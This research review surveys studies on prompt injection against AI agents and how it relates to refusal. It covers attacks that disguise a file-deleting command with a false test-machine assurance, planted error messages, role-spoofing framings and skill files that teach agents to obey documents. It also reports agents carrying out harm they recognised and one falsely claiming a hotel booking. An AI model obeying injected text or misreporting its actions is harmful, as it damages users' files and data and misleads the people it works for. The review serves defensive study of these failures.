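
A low success rate per attempt doesn't protect against someone who keeps trying. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of effective methods. They had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had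 to trigger.

### Resistance is mostly not refusal

Newer agents seem to resist injection mostly without refusing the request. *INFUSE* examined 26,220 runs by 19 models without added defences. According to a language model judge, agents followed the injected text in 19.6% of runs, averaged across the models. The judge recorded refusals in at most 1.0% of any model's runs. In most runs where the agent didn't follow the injection, the judge recorded no refusal.

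The true share of refusals may be higher, because the reported rate seems to count mainly agents that stopped work and probably misses many that rejected the injection and carried on. The judge gave each run one verdict, and its instructions reserved "outright refusal" for agents that declined to continue the task. It also answered a separate question about whether the agent had rejected the injected instruction at any point, even if it then finished the task. It is unclear from the paper which answer the refusal rate uses. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised a planted request to enable remote access, declined it in its reasoning and carried on writing documentation, and the researchers counted this as a refusal. But in an earlier version of the data, 98 of 100 refusals left the user's task undone.

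Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, 3.2%, but the researchers attribute this to a spending limit that cut its runs short. Automatic checks of the machine for traces such as changed passwords gave a rate of 11.4%. The researchers also compared the judge's verdicts with those of people and found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

The other studies had similar results, with one exception. Saban's program recorded only whether an agent followed the injection, but he describes the models as ignoring the text or reading it without following it. In the tests by Guo and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.4 ignored about two-thirds of the injected instructions that it read but didn't carry out. The exception is Opus 4.6 on the desktop, which openly identified the injection whenever it didn't comply and then kept to the legitimate steps. Opus 4.5 identified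 an injection in only 3 of 46 cases.

The kind of task may explain why Opus 4.6 was so open about it. An agent working through setup instructions has to decide what to do with each step, so it has a reason to mention the one it leaves out, while an agent filling in a leave form can pass over a banner without considering it. Nobody has tested this directly, and a change in how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 could also explain it.

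Safety filters are another way to test whether resisting injection is the same skill as recognising harmful requests. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are classifiers that developers use to catch harmful messages in chat. *INFUSE* tried both on its especially vulnerable tasks, where attacks succeeded in 58.2% of runs without a defence and about 44% with the filters. Liao and colleagues tried a small classifier trained to detect attempts to get around a model's rules, and it flagged none of their 50 injected pages. They also asked language models to look for injections, and the best one found 30%.

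These results fit the idea that an injected request often doesn't look harmful by itself, so a filter trained on harmful chat has little to detect. They don't prove it, because *INFUSE* asked the filters whether a text was an attempt to override the agent's instructions, which they don't normally judge.

### Refusal and resistance within one family of models

If resistance to injection came from the same training as refusal, the two should rise together from one model to the next. Google's Gemini models have rough figures for both. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on the original models and newer ones. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

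This comparison is slightly biased against the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because some of the attacks were selected for having succeeded against it. The researchers took at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 came from attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without those, its attack success rate would still be at least 36%, more than twice that of Gemini 3 Pro.

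Over roughly the same period, Gemini models continued to refuse few harmful requests from their users. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused one of the 52 harmful computer tasks in the study by Tian and colleagues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7 of 50 harmful phone tasks in the study by Sun, Chen and colleagues. The rise from 2% to 14% may not be a real improvement, because the tests were different. Gemini 3.1 Pro still agreed to most of its user's harmful requests, while the closely related Gemini 3 Pro resisted most of the replayed attacks.

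Gemini's improved resistance to injection may also be limited to certain attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 67% of the injected instructions in the coding files that Guo and colleagues used.

The injection and direct-refusal figures for Claude cover different models. Injection success in Anthropic's browser test fell sharply from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. Tian and colleagues measured direct refusals only for earlier Sonnet models and found no clear trend.

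Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model can ignore stray instructions in an email and still carry out harmful requests from its user. In the simulated apps that Lia and Roy Dipta used, ordinary injections hardly affected how many tasks the model completed. When it controlled a robot arm, it refused none of its user's harmful requests and carried out nearly all the injected ones.

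## Explanations tested on agents' behaviour

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly the opposite of GPT-6 Astra. It carried out few openly malicious requests from its user but obeyed almost every planted error message. Any explanation of how refusal relates to injection must fit both models' behaviour.

Four explanations fit some of these results:

- Agents refuse when they can see that an operation is dangerous, whoever asks for it.
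- Agents follow a stranger's text when it looks like part of the job their user gave them.
- Agents decide whether to refuse at the start of a run and rarely reconsider.
- Agents have learned to follow instructions in the material they read, because doing so usually helps the user.

More than one of them can be true, and several experiments bear on two at once.

### Refusing what looks dangerous

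If agents refuse whatever looks dangerous, we would expect them to refuse an openly destructive request whether it comes from the user or from a document, and to carry out the same operation from either source when the wording hides the danger. Refusals would then protect against injection only when the injected request is openly dangerous.

This fits an early test of Claude's computer-use beta, which Martin (2024) describes in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, a post for the security company HiddenLayer. The user asked Claude to open a PDF of setup instructions and set up a software environment. The PDF contained a command that deletes every file on the computer. Claude recognised the command as dangerous and stopped.

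Martin then disguised the command so that Claude couldn't tell what it did, but Claude was still reluctant to run something it couldn't read. When he also added a false assurance that the computer was a test machine where dangerous commands were acceptable, Claude ran the command and erased the file system.

The user's request and the operation stayed the same, and only the wording of the PDF changed. The result is weak evidence about current agents because the model is two years old and Martin gives no counts. His employer also sells software that detects such attacks. He didn't test the false assurance with an undisguised command, so it's unclear how much the disguise mattered. The assurance gives a reason to accept the danger rather than hiding it, and an honest user with a test machine might give the same reason.

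Fu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on Codex and Claude Code, with the attacks placed in error messages. Both mostly resisted several attacks that named a security-sensitive command, file path or permission change, but they followed attacks that resembled routine maintenance. The researchers then rewrote the failed attacks in the more general language of fault diagnosis, keeping the attacker's goal, the setting and the test for success the same. Several of the rewritten attacks began to work.

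The explicit wording hadn't stopped models outside those products, though. In a simple research program, the original attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials across five models. One attack, which would be hard to mistake for maintenance, had the agent send a private login key to an outside server. It succeeded in 294 of 300 trials (with a fake key and a test server). The products' resistance may come from their own instructions and checks, or from different underlying models, so it isn't safe to assume that language models in general share it.

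For desktop agents, the best support comes from user requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far less harm when Ding and colleagues rewrote harmless-sounding instructions as openly malicious ones. But in some of their logs, Claude recognised the problem and carried on. Claude Opus 4.5 identified a website as a gambling site and then wrote the strategy guide that the user wanted. It also read an abusive message word for word and forwarded it. The researchers interpret this to mean that Claude's safety training covers writing harmful content but not passing it on.

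Their agents also did worse on dangers that a person would notice at once. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 54.7% of tasks with a threat already on the screen, compared with 40.4% of tasks in which the agent caused the harm by carrying out its instructions. Whether a threat is noticeable also depends on the model. Opus 4.5 often recognised that a pop-up wasn't a genuine browser message, while Sonnet 4.5 treated most pop-ups as genuine.

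Some models did less harm when told to look for it. Ding and colleagues took 50 tasks on which Opus 4.5 had done harm in all three runs and added an instruction to identify and refuse harmful actions. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 50% for Opus 4.5 and from 98% to 84% for Sonnet 4.5, but barely changed for two small open-weight agents. So not checking explains about half of Opus's failures on these tasks.

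A model can also recognise a danger and fail to act on it within a single step. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks in which a sensible assistant would stop, ask or object. In one task, the user wants to protect confidential files by letting everyone read and change them. o4-mini wrote that this was insecure and named a safer setting, but then typed the command for the insecure one.

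A result with injected text points the other way. Rashidi put the same requests, written in several styles, in the first tool result that GPT-4o-mini read. A plain added sentence worked in 5 of 20 runs, an official-sounding order in 12 and a text that assigned the agent a new role in 15. If resistance came from noticing something suspicious, the plain sentence should have worked best. Rashidi reports no significant differences, but he compared each style only with the official-sounding one. By the same kind of test, a gap of 15 to 5 or wider would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones have had much more training against such conspicuous commands.

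### Following what looks like part of the job

An agent may follow an injected request because it seems to be part of the user's task. The agent then never considers refusing, because it doesn't see a separate request. If this explanation is right, injected requests should succeed more often when they resemble the user's task, no matter how readily the agent refuses harmful requests from its user.

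Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on *VPI-Bench*, the benchmark that Saban later reused. They built working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and a messaging app. The attacker's instruction appeared as a pop-up advertisement, an email or a chat message. A majority vote of three language models determined whether the agent had started on the attacker's task, and this verdict matched human labels in 98% of cases.

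In the email tests, the user asked the agent either to reply to emails or to summarise them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running as a browser agent, started on the attacker's task in 96.67% of runs when asked to reply and 16.67% when asked to summarise. Its overall rate for email, 56.7%, is the average of the two. That suggests each request was tested on ten cases with three runs each, and that the agent started on the attacker's task in 29 of 30 reply runs and 5 of 30 summary runs.

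A gap that wide can't be due to chance, but it comes from one model on one platform and probably only 20 cases. The two tasks also differ in more than how closely they resemble the attack. Summarizing only requires the agent to read, while replying requires it to write and send messages, so an agent that is already replying has the means to send data to an attacker.

The rest of the benchmark gives mixed support. The table shows how often Claude agents started the attacker's task. The desktop agents could use files and a shell, and ran in Anthropic's computer-use software.

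| Where the injected text appeared | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, desktop (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up on BBC News | 1.1 | 19.4 | 100 |
| Pop-up on Amazon | 5.6 | 47.8 | 100 |
| Pop-up on Booking.com | 17.8 | 59.4 | 100 |
| Chat message | 53.9 | 59.0 | 23.3 |
| Email | 46.2 | 38.5 | 41.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the desktop behaved as the explanation predicts. It almost never obeyed a pop-up while summarising the news, but it obeyed about half of the instructions in chats and emails, where the job is to work with messages from other people. The closest thing to refusal in the study was openly recognising the attack, which was rarest where the injected text fitted in best. Claude did this in about two-thirds of the runs on Booking.com and BBC News, but both desktop agents did it in less than 16% of the email runs.

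Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse order as a browser agent, obeying every pop-up but fewer than half of the messages. Cao and colleagues point out that Anthropic's computer-use software includes protections against injection that the browser agents lacked, and those protections may catch pop-ups better than emails. The browser and desktop agents also had different test cases. A pop-up may also look like part of the job, because the agent has to deal with it before returning to the page, as a coding agent has to deal with an error. But if both an unrelated pop-up and a related email count as "part of the job", the explanation can fit almost any result.

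Better-controlled evidence for this explanation comes from experiments outside the benchmark. Fu and colleagues found that the same injected text was far more effective in an error message that the agent had to resolve than in a file. Liao and colleagues found that, on the desktop, Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost stopped following injected steps when the user asked only for a report of the instructions. In both cases, the attacker's goal stayed the same and the agent's reason for using the text changed. Neither experiment can show whether the model mistook the text for its user's words, but measurements inside the model can address that question.

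### Deciding at the start

If an agent decides whether to refuse only when it first reads its user's request, it won't check instructions it later reads on a web page. Injected requests should then succeed more often than direct requests for the same operation, and more often the later they appear.

In the 250 tasks without pop-ups, Ding and colleagues recorded the step at which each agent first refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 almost always refused at the first step if they refused at all, whether the instructions sounded harmless or were openly malicious. After the fifth step, they refused in only one or two tasks per step. The researchers suggest that Claude checks the task once and then switches to carrying it out.

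The timing could also reflect when the danger became visible. Claude can refuse a harmless-sounding task at the first step only if the instruction or the first screenshot already reveals the danger. In tasks where the danger emerged later, it may also have been harder to see. MirrorGuard, the program that checks an agent's reasoning at every step, produced many of its refusals at the second and third steps, so there were still signs of danger to detect after the first step. However, MirrorGuard is overcautious, and one agent that used it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

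Other agents often refused late. On a phone, GPT-5.4 refused twice as many of its user's harmful requests over a full run as at the first step. The harmful purpose was in the request from the beginning, so the agent must have reconsidered after starting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused more website tasks partway through than at the start. Early refusal therefore seems to depend on the model and the test.

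#### Splitting the task

Splitting work among agents seems at first to support the early-decision explanation, because the agent that operates the screen never starts by reading the user's goal. In Ding and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded on 73.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked alone and on 92.7% when GPT-5 planned the work and Claude carried it out. Careless planning by GPT-5 doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate was still 90.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, calculated from the results for each group of tasks.

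Nearly all of the refusals in these systems came from the planner, before it had handed out any work. The operator refused only one or two of 80 tasks, whatever the size of the subtasks. It received a new instruction with each subtask, so it had several opportunities to make a first decision, but it rarely refused, because a subtask such as typing a username looks harmless. In the experiment with Claude on 43 tasks, the operator refused more often when it received the user's original instruction.

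The results of splitting the task therefore support the explanation based on visible danger better than the one based on timing. Splitting also matters for injection because, if a planner reads a planted instruction and turns it into a subtask, the operator receives it from the same agent that gives it all its legitimate orders. In the test by Lupinacci and colleagues, one model that refused to run malware for its user ran it under similar conditions.

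#### Injecting the text later

Two studies moved the injected text to a later point in the run. Rashidi's attacks on GPT-4o-mini worked less often in the second tool result than in the first, and in only 10% of runs in the third. They never worked in the fourth or fifth, mostly because the scenarios needed only three tools. The agent reached the injected text in the third result in 7 runs and followed it in 2 of them, compared with two-thirds of runs when the text was in the first result.

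These numbers are small, but they count somewhat against the prediction that success would rise with depth. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't follow the injected text at any position, partly because it resisted and partly because it called few tools and so often didn't see the text. Both agents called simulated functions rather than operating a screen.

Cao and colleagues tried the same thing with desktop agents. They put the attacker's email or chat message either first, where it appeared in the agent's first screenshot, or last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to the late message and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the early one. There were only a few dozen test cases and the two related models gave opposite results, so position doesn't appear to have a consistent effect.

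#### Repeating the user's question

A weaker version of the early-decision explanation is that the agent keeps checking but gradually loses track of what the user asked for. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* with harmful questions about images, such as how to pick the pocket of a person in a photo. Eleven models answered with and without tools for zooming, reading text, labelling objects and running code. With tools, the share of harmful questions they failed to refuse was 5.7 percentage points higher on average, and it was higher for every model on each of three benchmarks.

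Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew, even among questions that the same model had refused without tools. But a model that refuses has no need to call more tools, so long runs may be a result of compliance rather than its cause.

Repeating the question is a better test because the researchers controlled it. After the last tool result, Takehi and colleagues gave the model the user's question and image again. Failures to refuse fell for every model, by 7.6% on average. If that figure is a relative reduction, which would fit the researchers' description of the remedy as partial, it amounts to about three percentage points, or half of the increase that came with the tools. The repeated image alone probably wasn't responsible, because in another test a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to as many failures as a real one.

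Losing sight of the request can explain why agents with tools are less likely to refuse a user's harmful request. It explains less about injection, because injected text is often the last thing the agent has read, so a harmful request in it should be easy to notice. The agent instead loses sight of the user's task, which it needs to recognise that the injected request doesn't belong. None of these studies repeated the user's task to an agent that had just read an injection.

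### Learning to follow instructions in documents

People often ask an assistant to read a document and do what it describes. An agent that gets approval for this may learn to do what a document asks whether or not the user wants it done. If so, more experience of this kind should make injection more successful, even if none of that experience involved an attacker.

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenClaw, a personal agent that works with files, email and chat through tools. The tested versions keep learning from their users after release. Some learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to favour approved behaviour. In others the model stayed fixed, but after each conversation a second model drafted short lessons, called "skills", which the software added to the agent's instructions.

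In the learning phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and complete the task in it, and thanked the agent when it did. In the test phase, new content contained a similar task, such as creating a file or adding someone to a chat channel, but the user asked only for a report or a summary. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the task anyway.

Averaged over five kinds of task, it did so more often after learning, for every model. The increase was 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points with skills and 3.0 to 39.3 points with reinforcement learning. These results are for one order of the training conversations, and the size of the increase varied greatly with the order. For GPT-OSS-120B with reinforcement learning, it was 39.3 points in one order, 10.8 in another and 0.8 in the third. All 21 averages showed an increase.

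Wang and colleagues then changed what the agent learned from, using Qwen3.8-27B and the task of creating a file.

| Conversations the agent learned from | Carried out the unrequested task (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 12 in which the user asked for the task in the file and praised the agent for doing it | 35.8 |
| The same 12, but the user criticised the agent for doing it | 0 |
| 12 in which the file contained no task | 0 |
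| The 12 with praise, plus 12 in which the file contained no task | 35.0 |
| The 12 with praise, plus 12 in which the user praised the agent for leaving a task in the file alone | 5.8 |

The rows with and without praise differ only in the feedback, so the praise caused the increase. Ordinary reading tasks did not reduce it, but nearly all of it disappeared once the agent had also seen cases in which the right response was not to act on the instruction. The results for the written skills are consistent with this. Four of the 60 skill libraries included an instruction to ask the user before acting on instructions in a file. With those four, the agent carried out none of the injected tasks and still did 94% to 100% of its user's tasks.

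The effect also extended to harmful requests. The researchers gave the agent a library of seven skills that encouraged it to carry out instructions in files. They then tested it on 27 harmful instructions unlike anything in the learning phase, including instructions to delete files and invent calendar events. The agent carried them out in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 when the library was empty.

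That contrast overstates the effect of ordinary use. The library contained only skills of the harmful kind, and the 27 instructions had passed an initial screening. Deleting a file is also harmful only without permission, and no user asked for any of these operations directly. We therefore can't tell whether the agent would have refused them from its user, or whether it lost a tendency to refuse harmful requests or just a tendency to ignore instructions from anyone other than the user. Before the learning phase, the agents followed only 1% to 11% of injected tasks on average, although their makers had presumably trained them to be helpful with documents too.

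The training of commercial computer-use agents may contain the same imbalance, with many documents whose instructions the agent should follow and few whose instructions it should ignore. This is a guess by analogy, but it is consistent with the attacks that succeeded against otherwise resistant Claude models by using skill files and setup guides, which agents should normally follow.

Shayegani and colleagues describe a related habit in desktop agents that they call request-primacy, in which the agent acknowledges that a goal is harmful or impossible but pursues it anyway, citing the user's request as the reason. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, described a 20,000 GB area of disk space as unsafe and unrealistic on a 54 GB disk, but proceeded "as requested". On average, the nine models pursued a goal they should have questioned in 80.8% of the 90 tasks, but the researchers don't count how many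 of these cases involved request-primacy.

Request-primacy concerns the user's requests, so it seems to predict that agents will do more for their user than for a web page. It would extend to injection only if the agent came to treat text in a document as its user's request. Something like this happened to the OpenClaw agents. Wang and colleagues put markers around everything the agent read and told it to act on such text only with the user's authorisation. The injection rate fell from 95.0% to 37.5% with reinforcement learning and from 97.5% to 47.5% with skills. When the agent still failed, it reported that it had created the file "as requested", though the user had asked only what the file contained.

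### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports them for injected requests. An explanation ranks higher if an experiment changed only the proposed factor and if the result also holds for agents that operate a screen.

| Explanation | Best evidence on injected text | Evidence from agents that operate a screen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text looks like part of the job | Identical text worked far better in an error message than in a file (Fu and colleagues) | Good: injected steps failed when the user wanted only a report | Browser agents also obeyed unrelated pop-ups |
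| The danger is visible | Rewording revived attacks that two coding products had resisted (Fu and colleagues) | Good for the user's requests, one old demonstration for injected ones | Agents sometimes recognise a danger and carry on |
| Agents learned to follow documents | Praise for doing tasks in files raised injection success from 0 to 35.8% (Wang and colleagues) | None on injection | Tested only on learning after release |
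| Refusal happens early | Later text didn't succeed more often (Rashidi; Cao and colleagues) | Claude's refusals came at the first step in one benchmark | Other agents refuse late |

The first two explanations rank close together, and they probably describe different stages. An agent seems to consider following a text only if that text looks like part of the job, and visible danger can still stop the agent after that. In Martin's first test, the user had told Claude to follow the PDF, so its contents were part of the job, but Claude still stopped at a plainly destructive command. Similarly, in half of the setup guides, Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the harmful step and finished the others.

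The habit of following documents could explain why agents consider job-related text in the first of these stages. Of the four explanations, it has the cleanest causal test, and it ranks third only because no one has run that test on an agent that uses a screen or on the training a commercial model gets before release. The early-decision explanation ranks last because its main prediction about injection failed in both studies that tested it, although the first-step refusals that inspired it are real.

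## Evidence from inside the models

An agent that carries out an injected request may have missed the danger, mistaken the attacker's text for its user's, or recognised both the danger and the source and gone ahead anyway. Its actions look the same in all three cases, and its written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acted. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart in open-weight models, because anyone can record and change their internal calculations.

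### Reading and swapping internal states

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, which the next layer uses to calculate a new list. Together, these numbers make up the model's internal state. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers and holds 2,560 numbers per token after each one.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal state. To build one for harm, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record its state at one layer, and subtract the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This gives a direction, and a new request's position along it indicates how harmful the request is. Researchers score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless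 one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

An accurate probe shows that a model's internal state contains the information, but the model may never use it. Activation patching tests whether a state affects behaviour. Researchers save the state from one run, insert it at the same layer of a run on a different input, and let the model continue. If the output changes, the model's behaviour depends on something in that state. Any large change to the state can disrupt the output, so careful experiments repeat the swap with random values of the same overall size.

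### Harm stays readable when a model has tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used probes to investigate why models refuse less often when they can use tools. They gave eight open-weight models the harmful requests in AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, first in chat, then with the necessary tools visible but instructions to answer in prose, and finally with instructions to use the tools. One request was to book a hotel and tell clients where to meet for a drug handover. Qwen3-32B refused this in chat, but with tools it searched for hotels and emailed three clients a meeting place, claiming to have booked a hotel there.

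The table shows five of the models. The last two columns give the AUROC of harm probes built separately for chat and for tool use.

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Refused with tools visible, answering in prose (%) | Refused when told to use tools (%) | Harm probe in chat | Harm probe with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
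| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell by 84 points, but its probe score barely changed. Across the eight models, a probe built on chat also worked on tool use, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91. The models therefore still represented which requests were harmful while carrying them out. Refusals also fell as soon as the tools were visible, even though the model was told to answer in prose. Kumar and colleagues found little change when they gave chat models tools, so the effect may depend on the models or on how the developer presents the tools.

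Rodríguez and colleagues then compared requests with the same harm reading. In chat, models refused most harmful requests whatever the reading, but with tools they mostly refused only those with readings above a certain level. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The researchers conclude that tools raise the level of harm at which a model refuses but leave its recognition of harm largely intact.

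The chat results probably exaggerate this shift. AgentHarm's requests ask for actions, and a chatbot without tools can decline them because it is unable to perform them. In chat, the models also refused 30% to 82% of the harmless requests, counting replies that mentioned only a lack of tools as refusals. Some chat refusals of mildly harmful requests may therefore have had little to do with harm.

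The researchers also looked for the neurons that contribute most to the harm reading in each setting. In all seven models with a conventional design, disabling the neurons selected for one setting lowered that setting's harm reading more than disabling those selected for the other. This shows that the models represent harm partly through different neurons when they have tools. The experiment didn't measure refusals, so it doesn't show whether the models also refuse through different neurons.

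Refusals were also easier to break with tools than in chat. The researchers took requests that a model refused in both settings and ran an automatic search for added text that would make it comply. For Qwen3-32B, the search succeeded within 40 steps on 92% of requests with tools and 8% in chat, which is consistent with 11 and 1 out of 12 requests.

A smaller test used requests that were wrong only because of who would receive the information. In 250 scenarios, the system prompt prohibited the model from disclosing private information to unauthorised people, and the user then asked it to do so. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4% to zero, while gpt-oss-20b's fell only from 34.0% to 29.6%. The probes separated these requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. But each harmless request asked for an update containing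 no private information, so the probes may have detected this difference in wording rather than whether the disclosure was permitted.

All the requests in these tests came from the user. If the higher bar for refusing also applies to injected requests, an agent that refuses a harmful request in chat could carry it out once it has tools, whether the request is injected or comes from the user. The drop in refusals would then come from having tools, and the source of the request would have little effect.

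### Moving a refusal into an injected run

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used patching to study injection more directly. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer-service assistant for an invented company and told it to decline unrelated questions. They then sent it 300 messages, most of which tried to make it abandon that role, and it complied with 28% of the attacks in their main set. They counted a run as resisted if the model kept to its role, so resisting meant declining an off-topic request, which was not necessarily harmful.

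The researchers averaged the model's state over the runs in which it had resisted the attack, then swapped this average into the runs in which it had complied, at the last token before its reply. The swap had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it turned 92% of the compliant runs into resistant ones. A probe could tell whether the input contained an attack much earlier, from the first layer, with at least 80% accuracy.

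A test on identical prompts supports this result. The researchers used prompts that the model sometimes resisted and sometimes complied with across repeated runs. Swapping in the average from resisted runs raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%, while the average from compliant runs left it at 54%. Random numbers of the same size lowered it to 15%, so the average from resisted runs carried something specific to resisting.

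To test indirect injection, Wen and colleagues put the attacker's text inside what looked like a passage retrieved from a knowledge base. The model complied in 44 of the 60 pilot cases. The table shows the results of patching those 44 runs at the twenty-fourth layer.

| Source of the inserted average | Compliant runs turned into refusals |
|---|---|
| Direct attacks that the model had resisted | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
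| Indirect attacks that the model had resisted | 7 of 44 (15.9%) |

One reading is that the model has a single refusal mechanism that works for both direct and injected requests, and that the injected text failed to trigger it, whereas an internal state taken from a refused direct request did. If this is right, the model doesn't need a separate ability to refuse injected requests, only a better trigger for the one it has.

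The result supports the shared mechanism better than it supports the failed trigger, because by the twenty-fourth layer the inserted state may only encode that the model is about to decline. Forcing a model into that state would then produce a refusal whether or not it had recognised an attack. The researchers treat this layer as a place to influence the outcome, and they found that the signal had built up in earlier layers.

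The model complied with 73% of cases in the pilot, which presented the injected text as a support ticket. In a larger set of 600 indirect cases, it complied with 25%, slightly less than the 28% for direct attacks. So it wasn't generally more likely to comply with injected text, and its failure to refuse depended on the wording and framing, as it did in many of the behavioural tests.

The low figure for indirect states is weak evidence too, because the average behind it came from only 16 resisted runs. In the larger set, swapping in the average of the resisted indirect runs worked in 43.3% of cases at the last layer, exactly as often as swapping in random numbers. The researchers think that set's 300 different topics blurred the average. They report no random comparison for the 95.5%, although the same kind of swap clearly beat random numbers on direct attacks. Forty-four cases are enough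 to distinguish 95% from 16%, but they all come from one small model with one assigned role. The injected text was also inside the user's message, so no label identified it as a tool's output.

The method worked much less well in settings closer to real agents. On Mistral-7B agents that read poisoned tool results, inserting the resistant average did no better than random numbers at any layer. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the best swap worked in 21% of cases. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent's decision spreads over many generated tokens, so changing the state at a single token can't control it. This is a serious limit on applying the method to computer-use agents, which usually reason and act over many steps.

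### Who seems to be speaking

A model can resist an injected request without judging it harmful if it tracks who wrote each part of its input. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model might do this. It can rely on the labels that mark system prompts, user messages and tool results, or it can infer the speaker from the style and meaning of the text, for example by treating short instructions as the user's and structured data as a tool's. An attacker can control the style and meaning of injected text, but not its label if the software handles labels properly.

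Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to find out which cues models use to tell where text comes from. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under five labels: system prompt, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Because the text was identical, a probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output.

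Although these messages were labelled as tool output, the probes for four open-weight models gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The probes also identified text that sounded like a model's reasoning as reasoning, even when it was labelled as user text. A model's internal state for text labelled as the user's therefore seems to be much the same as its state for text that sounds like the user.

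The probe readings also tracked whether attacks worked. An agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a secret file elsewhere. The researchers put the same command in 212 framings, some of which attributed it to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the probe's reading of the command as user text was lowest to 70% when it was highest. The link held after the researchers accounted for whom the framing named as the speaker. A framing could still make a command more persuasive in other ways, so this alone doesn't prove that the agent complied because it mistook the command for the user's.

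A more controlled comparison used text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When a second model reworded the text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the probes no longer identified most of the reworded text as reasoning. This is good evidence that style affects whether attacks succeed, at least for attacks of this kind.

Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Fu and colleagues' experiment the same text worked far better in an error message than in a file. A model may combine style with other clues, such as whether the text responds to something the agent has just done. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the same kind of probe to detect injection in a Qwen and a Gemma model and got AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.82, which is better than chance but too weak for a reliable detector.

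### A source that is readable but has little effect

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether models distinguish a command they should carry out from one that is only material to work on. They placed the same command, such as a sum to calculate, after a request either to execute it or to summarise it as a note. They varied the quotation marks separately so that formatting wouldn't reveal which request came first. Probes distinguished the two cases with AUROCs of 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that saw only surface features, such as length and punctuation, did no better than chance.

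This is compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues that models lose track of the source. Here the user told the model how to treat the command, whereas Ye and colleagues tested text whose style conflicted with its label. A model could easily understand "summarise this note" and still give little weight to a label.

Researchers could read the distinction but couldn't necessarily use it to change what the model did. Yu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B through 240 attacks from the Slack part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call functions in simulated workplace apps. While the model worked, they pushed its internal state away from a chosen direction.

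| Change to the model's state | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5 |
| Away from "this is an instruction" | 31.6 |
| Along a random direction | 32.1 |
| Away from the average difference between successful and resisted attacks | 19.5 |

Pushing the model away from treating text as an instruction worked no better than pushing it in a random direction. The direction that did help came from comparing earlier runs where attacks succeeded with runs where they failed. That direction could reflect any difference between those runs, so it doesn't show what the model was getting wrong. Directions learned from one source of text worked poorly on others. One learned from tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but it hardly helped with Slack messages or stored memories.

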